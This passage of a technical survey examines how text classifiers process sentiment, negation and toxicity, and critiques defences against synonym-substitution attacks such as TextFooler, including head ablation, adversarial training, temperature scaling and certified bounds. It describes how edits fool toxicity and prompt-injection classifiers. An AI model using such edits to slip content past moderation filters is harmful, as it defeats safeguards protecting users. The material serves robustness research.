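Tigges and colleagues looked for this direction in several ways, using template reviews with simple adjectives. One method grouped the adjectives' vectors into two clusters and took the direction between their centres. Another used the weights of a logistic regression probe. A third searched for the direction that changed the model's answers most when patched. The table shows how often patching each direction reversed the preferred answer of the language model Pythia-1.4b, at the layer where it worked best.

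| Direction | Template reviews (%) | SST phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by searching for the largest effect | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Clusters | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The first direction worked on more than half of the real phrases, although the search used only template sentences. The probe's direction worked on far fewer, which is another sign that the most readable information isn't always what affects the output most. An earlier version, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, warns that the search may overfit its data or push vectors outside their normal range.

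Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction from the activations of a bigger Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took SST reviews that the model had labelled correctly and replaced the sentiment component at every position and layer with its average. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. On full IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction lowered accuracy to 57 per cent.

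The direction can also show context changing a word's polarity. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", GPT-2's vectors at "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and move to the positive side after a few layers. When Tigges and colleagues used the cluster direction on 27 similar examples, the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in 96 per cent of cases. This supports the order in the two-stage account, but the change begins well before layer 8. The earlier version also reports that directions learned from template reviews worked best on SST when patched near the middle of the network. A direction that reflected only the word embeddings might work best near the start.

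Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, an earlier "never" can change the vector at "fail", but later words can't. In "Great, another meeting", the vector at "Great" is the same no matter what follows, so the model has to combine the sarcasm with the praise at a later position.

Pythia often gathers sentiment information at punctuation marks. In stories beginning with sentences such as "Jack loves parties", Tigges and colleagues replaced the activations at the phrases with those from "hates" versions, while keeping the attention weights fixed. This reduced the model's preference for the right ending by 38 per cent. Replacing only the activations at commas and full stops reduced it by 37 per cent, and replacing both sets reduced it by 75 per cent. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, replacing the activations at the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of replacing those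 at the phrases. On SST reviews with commas, removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy from 100 to 82 per cent.

So a layer can be important because it moves sentiment to a new position, even if it doesn't change whether the sentiment is positive or negative. A two-stage description defined only by layer leaves out this movement.

### Larger models

Patching in larger models also suggests that context affects the result over many layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier could detect "not" at the negated word almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then carried information about the negated phrase to the last position. Blocking that attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

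Attention slightly later in the model, around layer 17, favoured answers associated with the negated word, as if "not" were absent. Llama answered 95.2 per cent of the positive prompts correctly but only 50.5 per cent of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4 per cent of the time, so the model had processed the negation, but other signals often outweighed it. Blocking attention to other words from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8 per cent.

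In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used patching on a task closer to text classification. They asked four Gemma and Qwen models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, how strongly they agreed with political statements. They then reworded the statements, either reversing the meaning with negations or opposites, or keeping the meaning and changing the grammar, for example from active to passive.

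The models' answers violated the expected relation most often when the rewrite reversed a statement's meaning. For the smallest Gemma model, the violation rate ranged from 3.5 to 27 per cent depending on the type of rewrite. These figures cover only pairs in which both answers were clearly for or against the statement.

Huang and colleagues copied vectors only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so they did not need to match words between sentences of different lengths. Copying complete vectors from the middle and later layers restored the original answer best for both kinds of rewrite. But copying late vectors at this position must restore the answer, whatever caused it to change. Huang and colleagues therefore describe these layers as places where copying is enough to restore the answer, and leave open where the change began.

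These models can all answer questions about sentiment or opinion without a separate classifier. Fewer patching studies examine models fine-tuned only to classify. In one, Walkowiak and colleagues applied approximate patching to XLM-RoBERTa, but they studied word endings rather than the order in which the model processes polarity and context.

### Edits that should flip a decision

The evidence supports a loose version of the two-stage account, in which word polarity is available early and context modifies it over a range of middle and later layers. It offers little support for a sharp boundary between the stages or for a single late group of layers that handles every kind of context.

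On this account, replacing a sentiment word with a weaker near-synonym can flip the label even if the later layers work normally, because those layers receive a weaker signal. Flips should therefore be most common when the two words differ greatly along the sentiment direction in the early layers. This fits Hauser and colleagues' finding that successful replacements tend to be rarer or less strongly associated with the correct label.

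One could test this on reviews whose label TextFooler has flipped. Copying only the sentiment component of the original word's vector back before the first layer would be more informative than copying the whole vector, which would just undo the edit. If this restored the original label and copying a random component did not, the word's polarity would explain the flip. If the label stayed wrong, some other property of the new word would be responsible.

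Negation should produce a different kind of error, in which the label stays the same when it should flip. Adding "not" initially leaves the polarity of "good" unchanged, so the label flips only if later processing outweighs that polarity. Llama made a similar error when it answered negated prompts as if "not" were absent, which it often did. Attacks that only substitute synonyms would miss these errors because they test whether the label stays the same when the meaning is unchanged.

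Replacing neutral words should rarely change the label, so word polarity alone can't easily explain why BERT changed its label when "film" became "films", unless training had given the two forms different associations. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, grammatical changes that preserved the meaning also altered some of the answers, so later layers may respond to wording as well as meaning.

Combining a word swap with negation gives the clearest test of whether later layers modify polarity or merely add more evidence. With s as the sentiment score, it compares two differences:

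s(good) − s(awful) and s(not good) − s(not awful)

If the model adds a fixed score for each word, the two differences are equal. If it applies "not" correctly, the second difference has the opposite sign from the first. Replacing "good" with a weaker synonym should then make "the movie was good" less positive but "the movie was not good" less negative.

To find the components responsible, a researcher would have to patch the representations of the sentiment word and the negation both separately and together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for some simplified connections that patching one component at a time can entirely miss interactions between components. But in a GPT-2 circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to, they found that changing one attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of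 only 2.6 per cent of its typical size. Negation is a harder case because it should reverse the effect of "good".

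## Attention heads behind the errors of toxicity classifiers

Most of the patching work on sentiment uses models trained to predict words, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, studied transformers fine-tuned to classify text. They looked for the attention heads behind a toxicity classifier's errors and tried to repair the classifier by switching those heads off. In the most striking case, switching off one head raised accuracy on adversarially edited texts from almost zero to about 70 per cent. Much of that gain seems to come from the classifier answering "non-toxic" more often.

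### Zeroing one head at a time

Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on each of two data sets, producing four classifiers. Jigsaw contains online comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. On test sets with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, the classifiers were 78 to 80 per cent accurate on Jigsaw and 82 to 86 per cent accurate on ToxiGen.

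They then ablated each of a classifier's 144 heads in turn, setting its output to zero. A formula in Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, shows how this can change a label. Every head adds a vector to the running total that the output layer finally reads. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, the lead of "toxic" over "non-toxic" is

lead = w · r + Σ w · H_h + Σ w · M_k

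where w is the output weights for "toxic" minus those for "non-toxic", r is the starting embedding, H_h is the output of head h, and M_k is the output of the small network in layer k. The term w · H_h does for a head what the polarity score does for a word. Zeroing the head removes this term and also changes whatever later layers would have computed from it.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured the effect on the loss,

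L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of "toxic". If the loss on ordinary texts rises when a head is silent, the classifier needs that head. If the loss on edited texts falls, the head was helping the edits to succeed. The table shows the top head by each measure, with changes in accuracy in percentage points. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0.

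| Classifier | Most needed on ordinary texts | Accuracy lost without it | Most harmful on edited texts | Accuracy gained without it | Gain from zeroing five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | L9H5 | 5.0 | L9H5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | L6H1 | 11.6 | L6H1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | L11H2 | 0.6 | L9H5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | L4H1 | 0.5 | L6H1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |

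On Jigsaw, the same head mattered most for both correct decisions and errors. On ToxiGen, silencing any single head barely affected the classifiers on ordinary texts, and silencing the most harmful head restored only about 24 points. In a larger safety classifier, the heads tied to errors were in the first layers, while those needed for correct decisions were deeper.

Within each architecture, the same head was the most harmful on both data sets. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to the architecture, but it could also be due to the pretrained weights, because both BERT classifiers started from the same weights, as did both RoBERTa classifiers.

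They also chose heads using a random half of the edited texts and tested them on the other half. The gains from one head changed by less than a point, so the choice of head does not depend on a few unusual texts.

### Silencing heads compared with retraining

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared silencing the two most harmful heads with two kinds of retraining. One shifts the word embeddings slightly during training, in the direction that most increases the loss. The other adds edited texts to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary texts, then on edited texts.

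| Classifier | No defence | Two heads silenced | Disturbed embeddings | Edited texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

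Silencing heads worked best on Jigsaw, although for BERT it only matched adding edited texts. On ToxiGen, adding edited texts worked best and silencing heads worked worst. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the right repair depends on whether the classifier concentrates its decision in one head or spreads it across many.

Training with disturbed embeddings was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on edited texts fell from 69.0 to 12.4 per cent after one more pass through the training data, and the table shows only the best pass. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the dominant head but did not test this, for example by repeating the training with that head silenced.

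The ordinary Jigsaw texts in this comparison have their natural mix of labels, with only 7.9 per cent toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would therefore be 92.1 per cent accurate. Both classifiers retrained on edited Jigsaw texts score below that, so they must wrongly flag many harmless comments. Silencing heads has the opposite effect, making the classifiers flag fewer comments as toxic.

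### Which comments the repair recovers

The edits could fool a Jigsaw classifier in either direction. When "USA" became "us" in "the immigration system in the USA is full of absurdities", a harmless comment received the label "toxic". When "observations" became "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles", an insult passed as non-toxic. If the dominant head detects toxicity, silencing it can correct only the first kind of error, as these invented numbers show:

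| Edited comment | Push towards "toxic" from the head | Push from everything else | Label | Label with the head silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +2 | −1.5 | toxic | non-toxic |
| Toxic | +0.5 | −1 | non-toxic | non-toxic |

Most of the edited Jigsaw texts were non-toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga started with 7,400 comments, 583 of them toxic, and the edits fooled BERT on 5,026 and RoBERTa on 2,415. Even if every toxic comment was in both sets, a program that always answered "non-toxic" would still correctly label about 88 per cent of the texts that fooled BERT and 76 per cent of those that fooled RoBERTa. With five heads silenced, BERT reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on the held-out half and RoBERTa reached 77.0 per cent, so the repair did about as well as that program.

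Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the share of toxic texts and silenced two heads each time. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points at three of the five shares they tested.

| Classifier | Gain on edited texts, 10% toxic | 50% | 90% | Loss on ordinary texts, 10% toxic | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.5 | 36.4 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 87.1 | 48.6 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
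| BERT, ToxiGen | 31.7 | 23.9 | 15.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 27.3 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

These figures make it possible to estimate the gain for each label separately. If r is the toxic share, the overall gain is

gain = r × (gain on toxic texts) + (1 − r) × (gain on non-toxic texts)

For BERT on Jigsaw, the values at 10 and 90 per cent imply a gain of about 74 points on non-toxic texts and none on toxic ones. For RoBERTa, they imply a gain of about 97 points on non-toxic texts and practically none on toxic ones. Both estimates predict the gain at 50 per cent to within a point. Silencing the heads thus corrected most of the errors that the edits had caused on non-toxic comments, but almost none of the errors on toxic ones.

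By the same calculation for ordinary Jigsaw comments, the repair lowers BERT's accuracy on toxic comments by about 21 points and RoBERTa's by about 41, while slightly raising both models' accuracy on harmless ones. Combined with the accuracies on the balanced and natural test sets, these changes imply that RoBERTa caught roughly 63 per cent of toxic comments before the repair and 21 per cent after it. For BERT, the share fell from about 59 to 38 per cent.

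The drop looks small on the natural mix, at 0.2 and 0.6 points, because toxic comments are rare there. On a balanced mix, silencing just the dominant head lowers performance by 5.0 points for BERT and 11.6 for RoBERTa. The balanced figures are more relevant because a moderation filter is meant to catch toxic comments, even when they are rare.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga use the varying losses in performance as evidence that the dominant heads selectively detect toxicity. This interpretation fits the results well, but it undermines the claim that silencing those heads makes the classifier robust, because silencing them may only make it flag fewer comments. A developer could do the same by raising the probability threshold for labelling a comment toxic. Showing that silencing a head does more than this would require comparing it with a raised threshold that flags the same number of ordinary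 comments.

Bouger and colleagues found a milder version of the same shift in a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections, texts meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They disabled the six heads that contributed most to correct detections. On 30,000 prompts, one third of them attacks, the classifier then missed 257 more attacks and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts.

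On ToxiGen, a shift towards one label can't explain the whole gain, because both classifiers improve on toxic and non-toxic texts. The estimated gains for BERT are about 34 points on non-toxic texts and 13 on toxic ones, and for RoBERTa about 26 and 40. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that L6H1 in the RoBERTa classifier leans towards "non-toxic" on ToxiGen, the opposite of its role on Jigsaw. The most harmful head may therefore be in the same position for both data sets but have a different effect.

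The mix of labels may also affect their comparison of demographic groups. With two heads silenced, BERT's accuracy on edited Jigsaw comments rose by 57.5 points for comments about white people and 49.7 for comments about Black people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute such differences to heads that the attack exploits more for some groups than for others. But a group would also show a smaller gain if more of the edited comments about it were toxic to begin with. Some of the largest gains, such as 90 points for comments about Hindus, come from fewer than 30 texts.

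### Texts selected for fooling the classifier

Both data sets have another problem. Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only the edited texts that fooled the intact classifier, so accuracy started near zero and could hardly fall further. With only two labels, flipping a wrong answer makes it right. Many of these texts probably lie just across the boundary between the labels, where even an arbitrary change to the classifier can flip them back.

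Random changes to an image classifier can alter its answers more often for manipulated or misread images than for ordinary ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, randomly altered 1 per cent of the neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. The altered networks gave a different answer from the original for 1.3 per cent of ordinary images, 14.6 per cent of unmanipulated images that the original had misread, and 12 to 51 per cent of manipulated images, depending on the attack.

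Changing the text instead of the network can also correct a classifier's errors. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, took news texts that TextFooler had edited to fool a convolutional classifier and masked 40 per cent of the words at random. This restored the correct label for about half of them, while accuracy on the original texts stayed above 90 per cent. A 24-point gain on ToxiGen therefore doesn't show that the silenced head caused the errors.

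The held-out test can't settle this, because both halves contain only texts that fooled the intact classifier. A comparison with random heads is needed, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report one. Their maps of all 144 heads partly make up for this on Jigsaw, where one head reduces the loss far more than the others. On ToxiGen the effects are smaller and spread across more heads, so random heads might restore a good part of the 24 points.

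Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, made such a comparison when they tried to reduce toxic output from the language model Mistral-7B. Reversing the sign of 32 selected heads' outputs cut the number of toxic responses to 66 per cent of its original level on one set of prompts and 49 per cent on another. For ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer, the median results were 113 and 95 per cent, so the choice of heads clearly mattered.

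Even a head that passes this test may do something more general than the task suggests. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose five GPT-2 heads that seemed important for copying a word from earlier in a text. On new examples, silencing them did more harm than silencing any of 1,000 random sets of five heads. But they also mattered for arithmetic, and a larger rerun found no reliable sign that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

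Huang also shows how a programming choice can invalidate an ablation. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before adding them to the running total, so writing zeros after this step removes part of every head's output. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of real single-head ablations (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Even a correct ablation gives the later layers an input they never received in training. Replacing the head's output with its average would keep that input closer to those in training.

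*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* disabled heads more gently, by making each one attend equally to every token. Disabling some heads improved ordinary accuracy on every task tested. For two of the tasks, the paper reports that disabling even a randomly chosen head improved accuracy on average. Better accuracy after disabling a head is therefore weak evidence that the head caused errors.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report a fresh attack on the repaired classifiers, which would test robustness more directly. Their edits targeted the intact classifiers, and edits that fool one model often fail against another, as TextFooler's did. Silencing two heads in effect creates a different model, so its success on old edits is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The accuracies after retraining have the same weakness if they come from edits made against the original classifiers.

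Testing a classifier's robustness requires a fresh attack, because accuracy on ordinary texts can stay nearly the same while robustness changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that removing either head from a tiny two-head model left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Under attack, removing one head lowered accuracy to 90 per cent, while removing the other left it at 100. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports a similar result for BERT, where random pruning lowered ordinary accuracy on news and film reviews by only about one point but left the classifier easy to fool.

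### Concentrated and distributed decisions

The ablations on ordinary texts are the best evidence for a real difference between the data sets, because they don't depend on texts chosen to fool the classifier. Silencing the most important head raised the loss by 0.132 and 0.178 on Jigsaw, but only by 0.020 and 0.011 on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that Jigsaw's labels depend more on particular words, while ToxiGen's subtler statements need more processing.

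If each head has only a small effect, a distributed decision could work in two ways. Many heads may each add a little evidence, or several may carry the same evidence and make up for any one that is missing. Transformers can contain a lot of such duplication. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed up to 40 per cent of BERT's heads without a noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply when more were removed. To distinguish the two cases, one would have to silence heads in groups and check whether the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, which would suggest duplication.

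A dominant head does not have to be where the label originates. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ablated only attention heads and left the word embeddings and the small networks between attention steps intact. The embedding of an insult may already favour "toxic", with L9H5 mainly carrying that information to the position the output layer reads. Ablating the head would then greatly impair classification even though the embeddings encode the label. Patching the insult's embedding and the head's output separately, on the same pairs of comments, would help to show whether the label originates in the head or the head mainly carries it.

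The attacks on the toxicity classifiers don't show that concentrated decisions are more brittle. They succeeded against BERT about equally often on Jigsaw and ToxiGen, at 67.9 and 69.1 per cent of texts, and against RoBERTa much less often on Jigsaw, at 32.6 against 60.8 per cent, though the different mixes of labels make this comparison uncertain. It seems natural to expect concentrated decisions to be more brittle, since an edit has to disrupt only one head, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) trains language models to spread their safety behaviour over more heads for this reason.

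Spreading a decision over many heads protects it if one head fails, but not necessarily if the text changes. If 20 heads all respond to the same insult, replacing that word weakens all 20. Recurrent encoders that spread a word's signal over many positions have the same limitation. Extra heads help against edits only if they use different evidence, such as the rest of the sentence.

When one head dominates, developers at least know which one to monitor. Furniturewala and Zubiaga propose detecting attacks by monitoring the harmful heads while the classifier runs. Unlike silencing them, monitoring would leave the toxicity detector working, but they have not yet tested whether a head's activity distinguishes edited comments from ordinary ones.

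## Defences applied to the embeddings, the attention weights or the whole network

Silencing attention heads alters a classifier after training, but most other defences change how it is trained, often by disturbing one part of the network and training the whole network to give the right label anyway. If protecting one part makes synonym attacks fail, the brittleness may arise there, but this evidence is rarely clear because training usually adjusts many layers at once and some defences only hinder the attacker's search.

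### Shifting the word embeddings

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label to inputs that someone has changed for the worse. Searching for a harmful synonym edit to every training text would take too long, so several methods shift the embeddings instead:

min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(e + δ; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, e the embeddings of a text and δ the shift. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested three such methods, called PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. With their settings, a training step goes roughly like this:

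1. The program computes how the loss would change if each embedding moved slightly.
2. It moves the embeddings a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. It repeats this five times, keeping the length of the shift at or below 1.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the shifted embeddings.

The methods differ mainly in how they reuse the gradients from these steps. On SST-2, a two-label version of SST, training with these methods took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long as ordinary training.

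### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin compared these methods with five others on six data sets. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from the other. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a larger model designed to turn texts into vectors. The attacks were TextFooler and TextBugger, both with default settings. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2 in per cent.

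| Defence | What changes in training | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 |
| PGD | Embeddings shifted | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| FreeLB | Embeddings shifted | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 |
| TAVAT | Embeddings shifted | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 |
| Flooding-X | Loss kept from falling below a set level | 89.8 | 11.6 | 30.4 |
| Label smoothing | Target probabilities below 1 | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 |
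| Adversarial label smoothing | Variant of the above | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 |
| TTSO | High temperature | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| TTSO++ | High temperature that varies slightly | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

The pattern was similar for the other encoders. Each cell below gives accuracy under TextFooler with no defence, with the best of the three embedding methods, and with TTSO.

| Data set | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
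|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6 / 10.7 / 41.6 | 7.8 / 9.2 / 45.6 | 8.6 / 11.0 / 55.0 | 6.6 / 6.7 / 46.0 |
| MR | 3.9 / 12.9 / 35.3 | 6.8 / 6.3 / 42.4 | 9.9 / 10.6 / 47.8 | 5.2 / 6.1 / 41.1 |
| MRPC | 2.3 / 11.5 / 41.6 | 6.1 / 10.0 / 46.4 | 3.0 / 8.6 / 50.8 | 4.8 / 5.5 / 43.9 |
| SciTail | 44.5 / 52.2 / 52.0 | 42.8 / 46.4 / 51.3 | 47.0 / 50.2 / 55.1 | 45.0 / 50.8 / 54.4 |

On the two common-sense tests, which Wang and Lin ran only with RoBERTa and TextFooler, TTSO added about one point. TAVAT scored 62.3 per cent on SIQA, against 59.2 for TTSO, but did slightly worse than TTSO on CSQA.

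The embedding methods probably gain so little because their shifts don't resemble real replacements. The direction that raises the loss fastest usually leads to a point that matches no word, while the vector of an actual synonym may lie in another direction or beyond the permitted distance. Training the network to tolerate small shifts around "moving" gives little protection against a swap to "touching" if "touching" is further away. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler is 10.3 per cent without a defence, 29.0 with FreeLB and 45.3 with FreeLB++, which allows larger shifts. Training on real words also seems to help more, as it did when Hauser and colleagues added texts with randomly replaced words.

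### Why a high training temperature looks so effective

TTSO stands for training-time temperature scaling optimisation, which Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, introduced as a defence. It changes only how the classifier turns its label scores l into probabilities during training:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

Wang and Lin set the temperature T to 10. With two labels and T = 1, the correct label gets a probability of 0.993 when its score leads by 5. At T = 10, it needs a lead of 50 to get the same probability, so training pushes the scores much further apart. This is meant to force an attacker to change the scores by more to flip the label.

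But the large scores also hide the attacker's progress. If the finished classifier runs at T = 1, a lead of 50 gives a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. If deleting "superb" cuts the lead to 40, the probability still rounds to 1, so TextFooler can't rank "superb" as more important than "the".

Raina and colleagues separated the two effects by recalibrating the classifier before attacking it. An attacker with access to the label scores divides them by a number that makes the probabilities informative again, searches for harmful edits, and then tries those edits on the original classifier. Dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which label ranks first, so an edit that fools one version fools the other. These are DeBERTa's accuracies under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, the film reviews that Wang and Lin call MR:

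| Classifier | Direct attack (%) | Attack after recalibration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, with its scores scaled up after training | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Trained at T = 200 | 56.6 | 26.8 |

The second classifier gives every possible text the same label as the first, so its extra 37 points come entirely from a failed search. TextFooler's rankings of words by importance had an average correlation of only 0.29 between the two versions. High-temperature training does seem to bring a real gain, but a smaller one, of about 8 points over a comparable model trained at T = 1. On news topics, however, raising the temperature from 1 to 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5 to 23.5 per cent.

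Wang and Lin mention the attacks' default settings but no recalibration, so much of TTSO's lead in the benchmark may also come from the attacks' search failing. For BERT on these film reviews at T = 10, they report a gain of 31 points under TextFooler, whereas Raina and colleagues found a gain of 5 points after recalibration. The set-ups evidently differed in other ways too, since undefended BERT scored 3.9 per cent in one study and 21.0 per cent in the other.

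TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant, sets the temperature separately for each text:

T = 10 + 0.5 H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the classifier is least certain. TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the researchers credit this to adjusting the temperature T according to H(p). With two labels, however, H(p) can't exceed 0.69, so T always lies between 10 and 10.35, and such a small variation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

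### Disturbing the attention scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied adversarial training to attention. They used the recurrent classifiers in which Jain and Wallace had found that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. At each training step, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the attention scores and add the disturbance

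r = ε g / |g|

before the softmax. The classifier then learns to give the right label with the disturbed scores.

The correct label for "dull plot, superb acting" is "positive". A disturbance of length 0.5 raises the attention score of "dull" from 2 to 2.35 and lowers that of "superb" from 2 to 1.64. The output drops from +0.44 to −0.61, which flips the label even though no word has changed. Training can correct this by making "superb" more positive. If the model has an encoder, training can also encode the decision at every position, which protects the label when the attention weights change but not when "superb" is replaced.

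In a second version, the disturbance at each word depends on how its attention score differs from those of the other words in the sentence. Kitada and Iyatomi report that this version gave the best predictions on nine of ten tasks, and that its attention weights agreed more closely with gradients on all of them. These results concern ordinary accuracy and interpretability, so they don't show whether the method helps against synonym substitution.

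Zonghan Yang and Yang Liu proposed robust prefix-tuning in 2022. It acts on every layer of a language model without changing the model's weights. Ordinary prefix-tuning trains a prefix, a set of vectors that every layer can attend to as if they came before the text, to make the model output the right label. The robust version also records each layer's activations on correctly classified training texts. When new texts arrive, it tunes an additional prefix that pulls their activations towards the recorded pattern. If this restores the correct label, the adversarial edit had probably pushed the activations outside their usual range, but we can't tell where the error began because the correction applies to every layer.

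### Proving that no synonym flips the label

All the results so far depend on how well an attack searches. Certified robustness is a proof that the label stays the same for every permitted combination of synonyms. Trying every combination is impractical, because a text in which 20 words each have eight possible replacements has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions. A proof therefore has to limit how much the model's output can change, without running the model on each version.

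One older method, interval bound propagation, replaces each word's embedding with a range that covers all the word's synonyms, then computes the resulting range of values after every layer. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to prove robustness even when no synonym substitution would change the label.

Bouri and Saoud propose a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is an upper limit, valid for every input, on how fast output i can change when input number j changes. If a replacement changes the inputs by δ, then

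|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Suppose a classifier has a single output, a positive score means "positive", and the embedding of "film" has two numbers with limits of 0.8 and 0.5 (all invented). The list of synonyms contains "movie" and "picture":

| Replacement | Change in the embedding | Largest possible change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| movie | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.29 |
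| picture | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36 |

If the original output is +0.60, neither replacement can bring it below +0.24, which proves that the label cannot change. If a second word can also move the output by 0.36, the total is 0.72 and the proof fails, although the label may still stay the same. Halving the limits to 0.18 would extend the proof to three such replacements, provided the original output stayed at +0.60. If the output also halved, the proof would still cover only one.

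Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for three kinds of encoder. In a convolutional network, the limits are the sizes of the largest relevant filter weights. In S4, which updates a running state with linear formulas, they come from products of the learned matrices. An LSTM's gates are not linear, so the program has to work out the range of each gate and take the steepest possible response. Training then adds the entries of M to the usual classification loss:

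loss = (1 − β) × classification loss + β Σ M_ij

For a BiLSTM on IMDB, the sum of the entries was 45.3 with this penalty and 96.5 without it. Under an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, accuracy rose from 0.2 to 76.8 per cent, while accuracy without an attack stayed at about 89 per cent. The S4 model reached 49.4 per cent under the same attack. Training a BiLSTM with the penalty took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes with interval bound propagation.

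Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3 per cent on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", but this is accuracy under one attack. A certified figure would count only the texts for which the inequality proves the label safe, so it could not overestimate robustness. Accuracy under attack can, because the search may miss a harmful edit. The matrix also covers the network only up to the encoder's output, which leaves out the layer that chooses the label. For the BiLSTM, it covers only the last step in each direction. Those steps take the last and the first word as direct input, but the other words affect them through earlier steps, which the bound does not cover.

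### Limiting curvature as well

The successor to this method, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, adds a smooth growth bound tensor T for LSTMs and convolutional networks. Its entries limit curvature, which is how fast the sensitivities themselves change:

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

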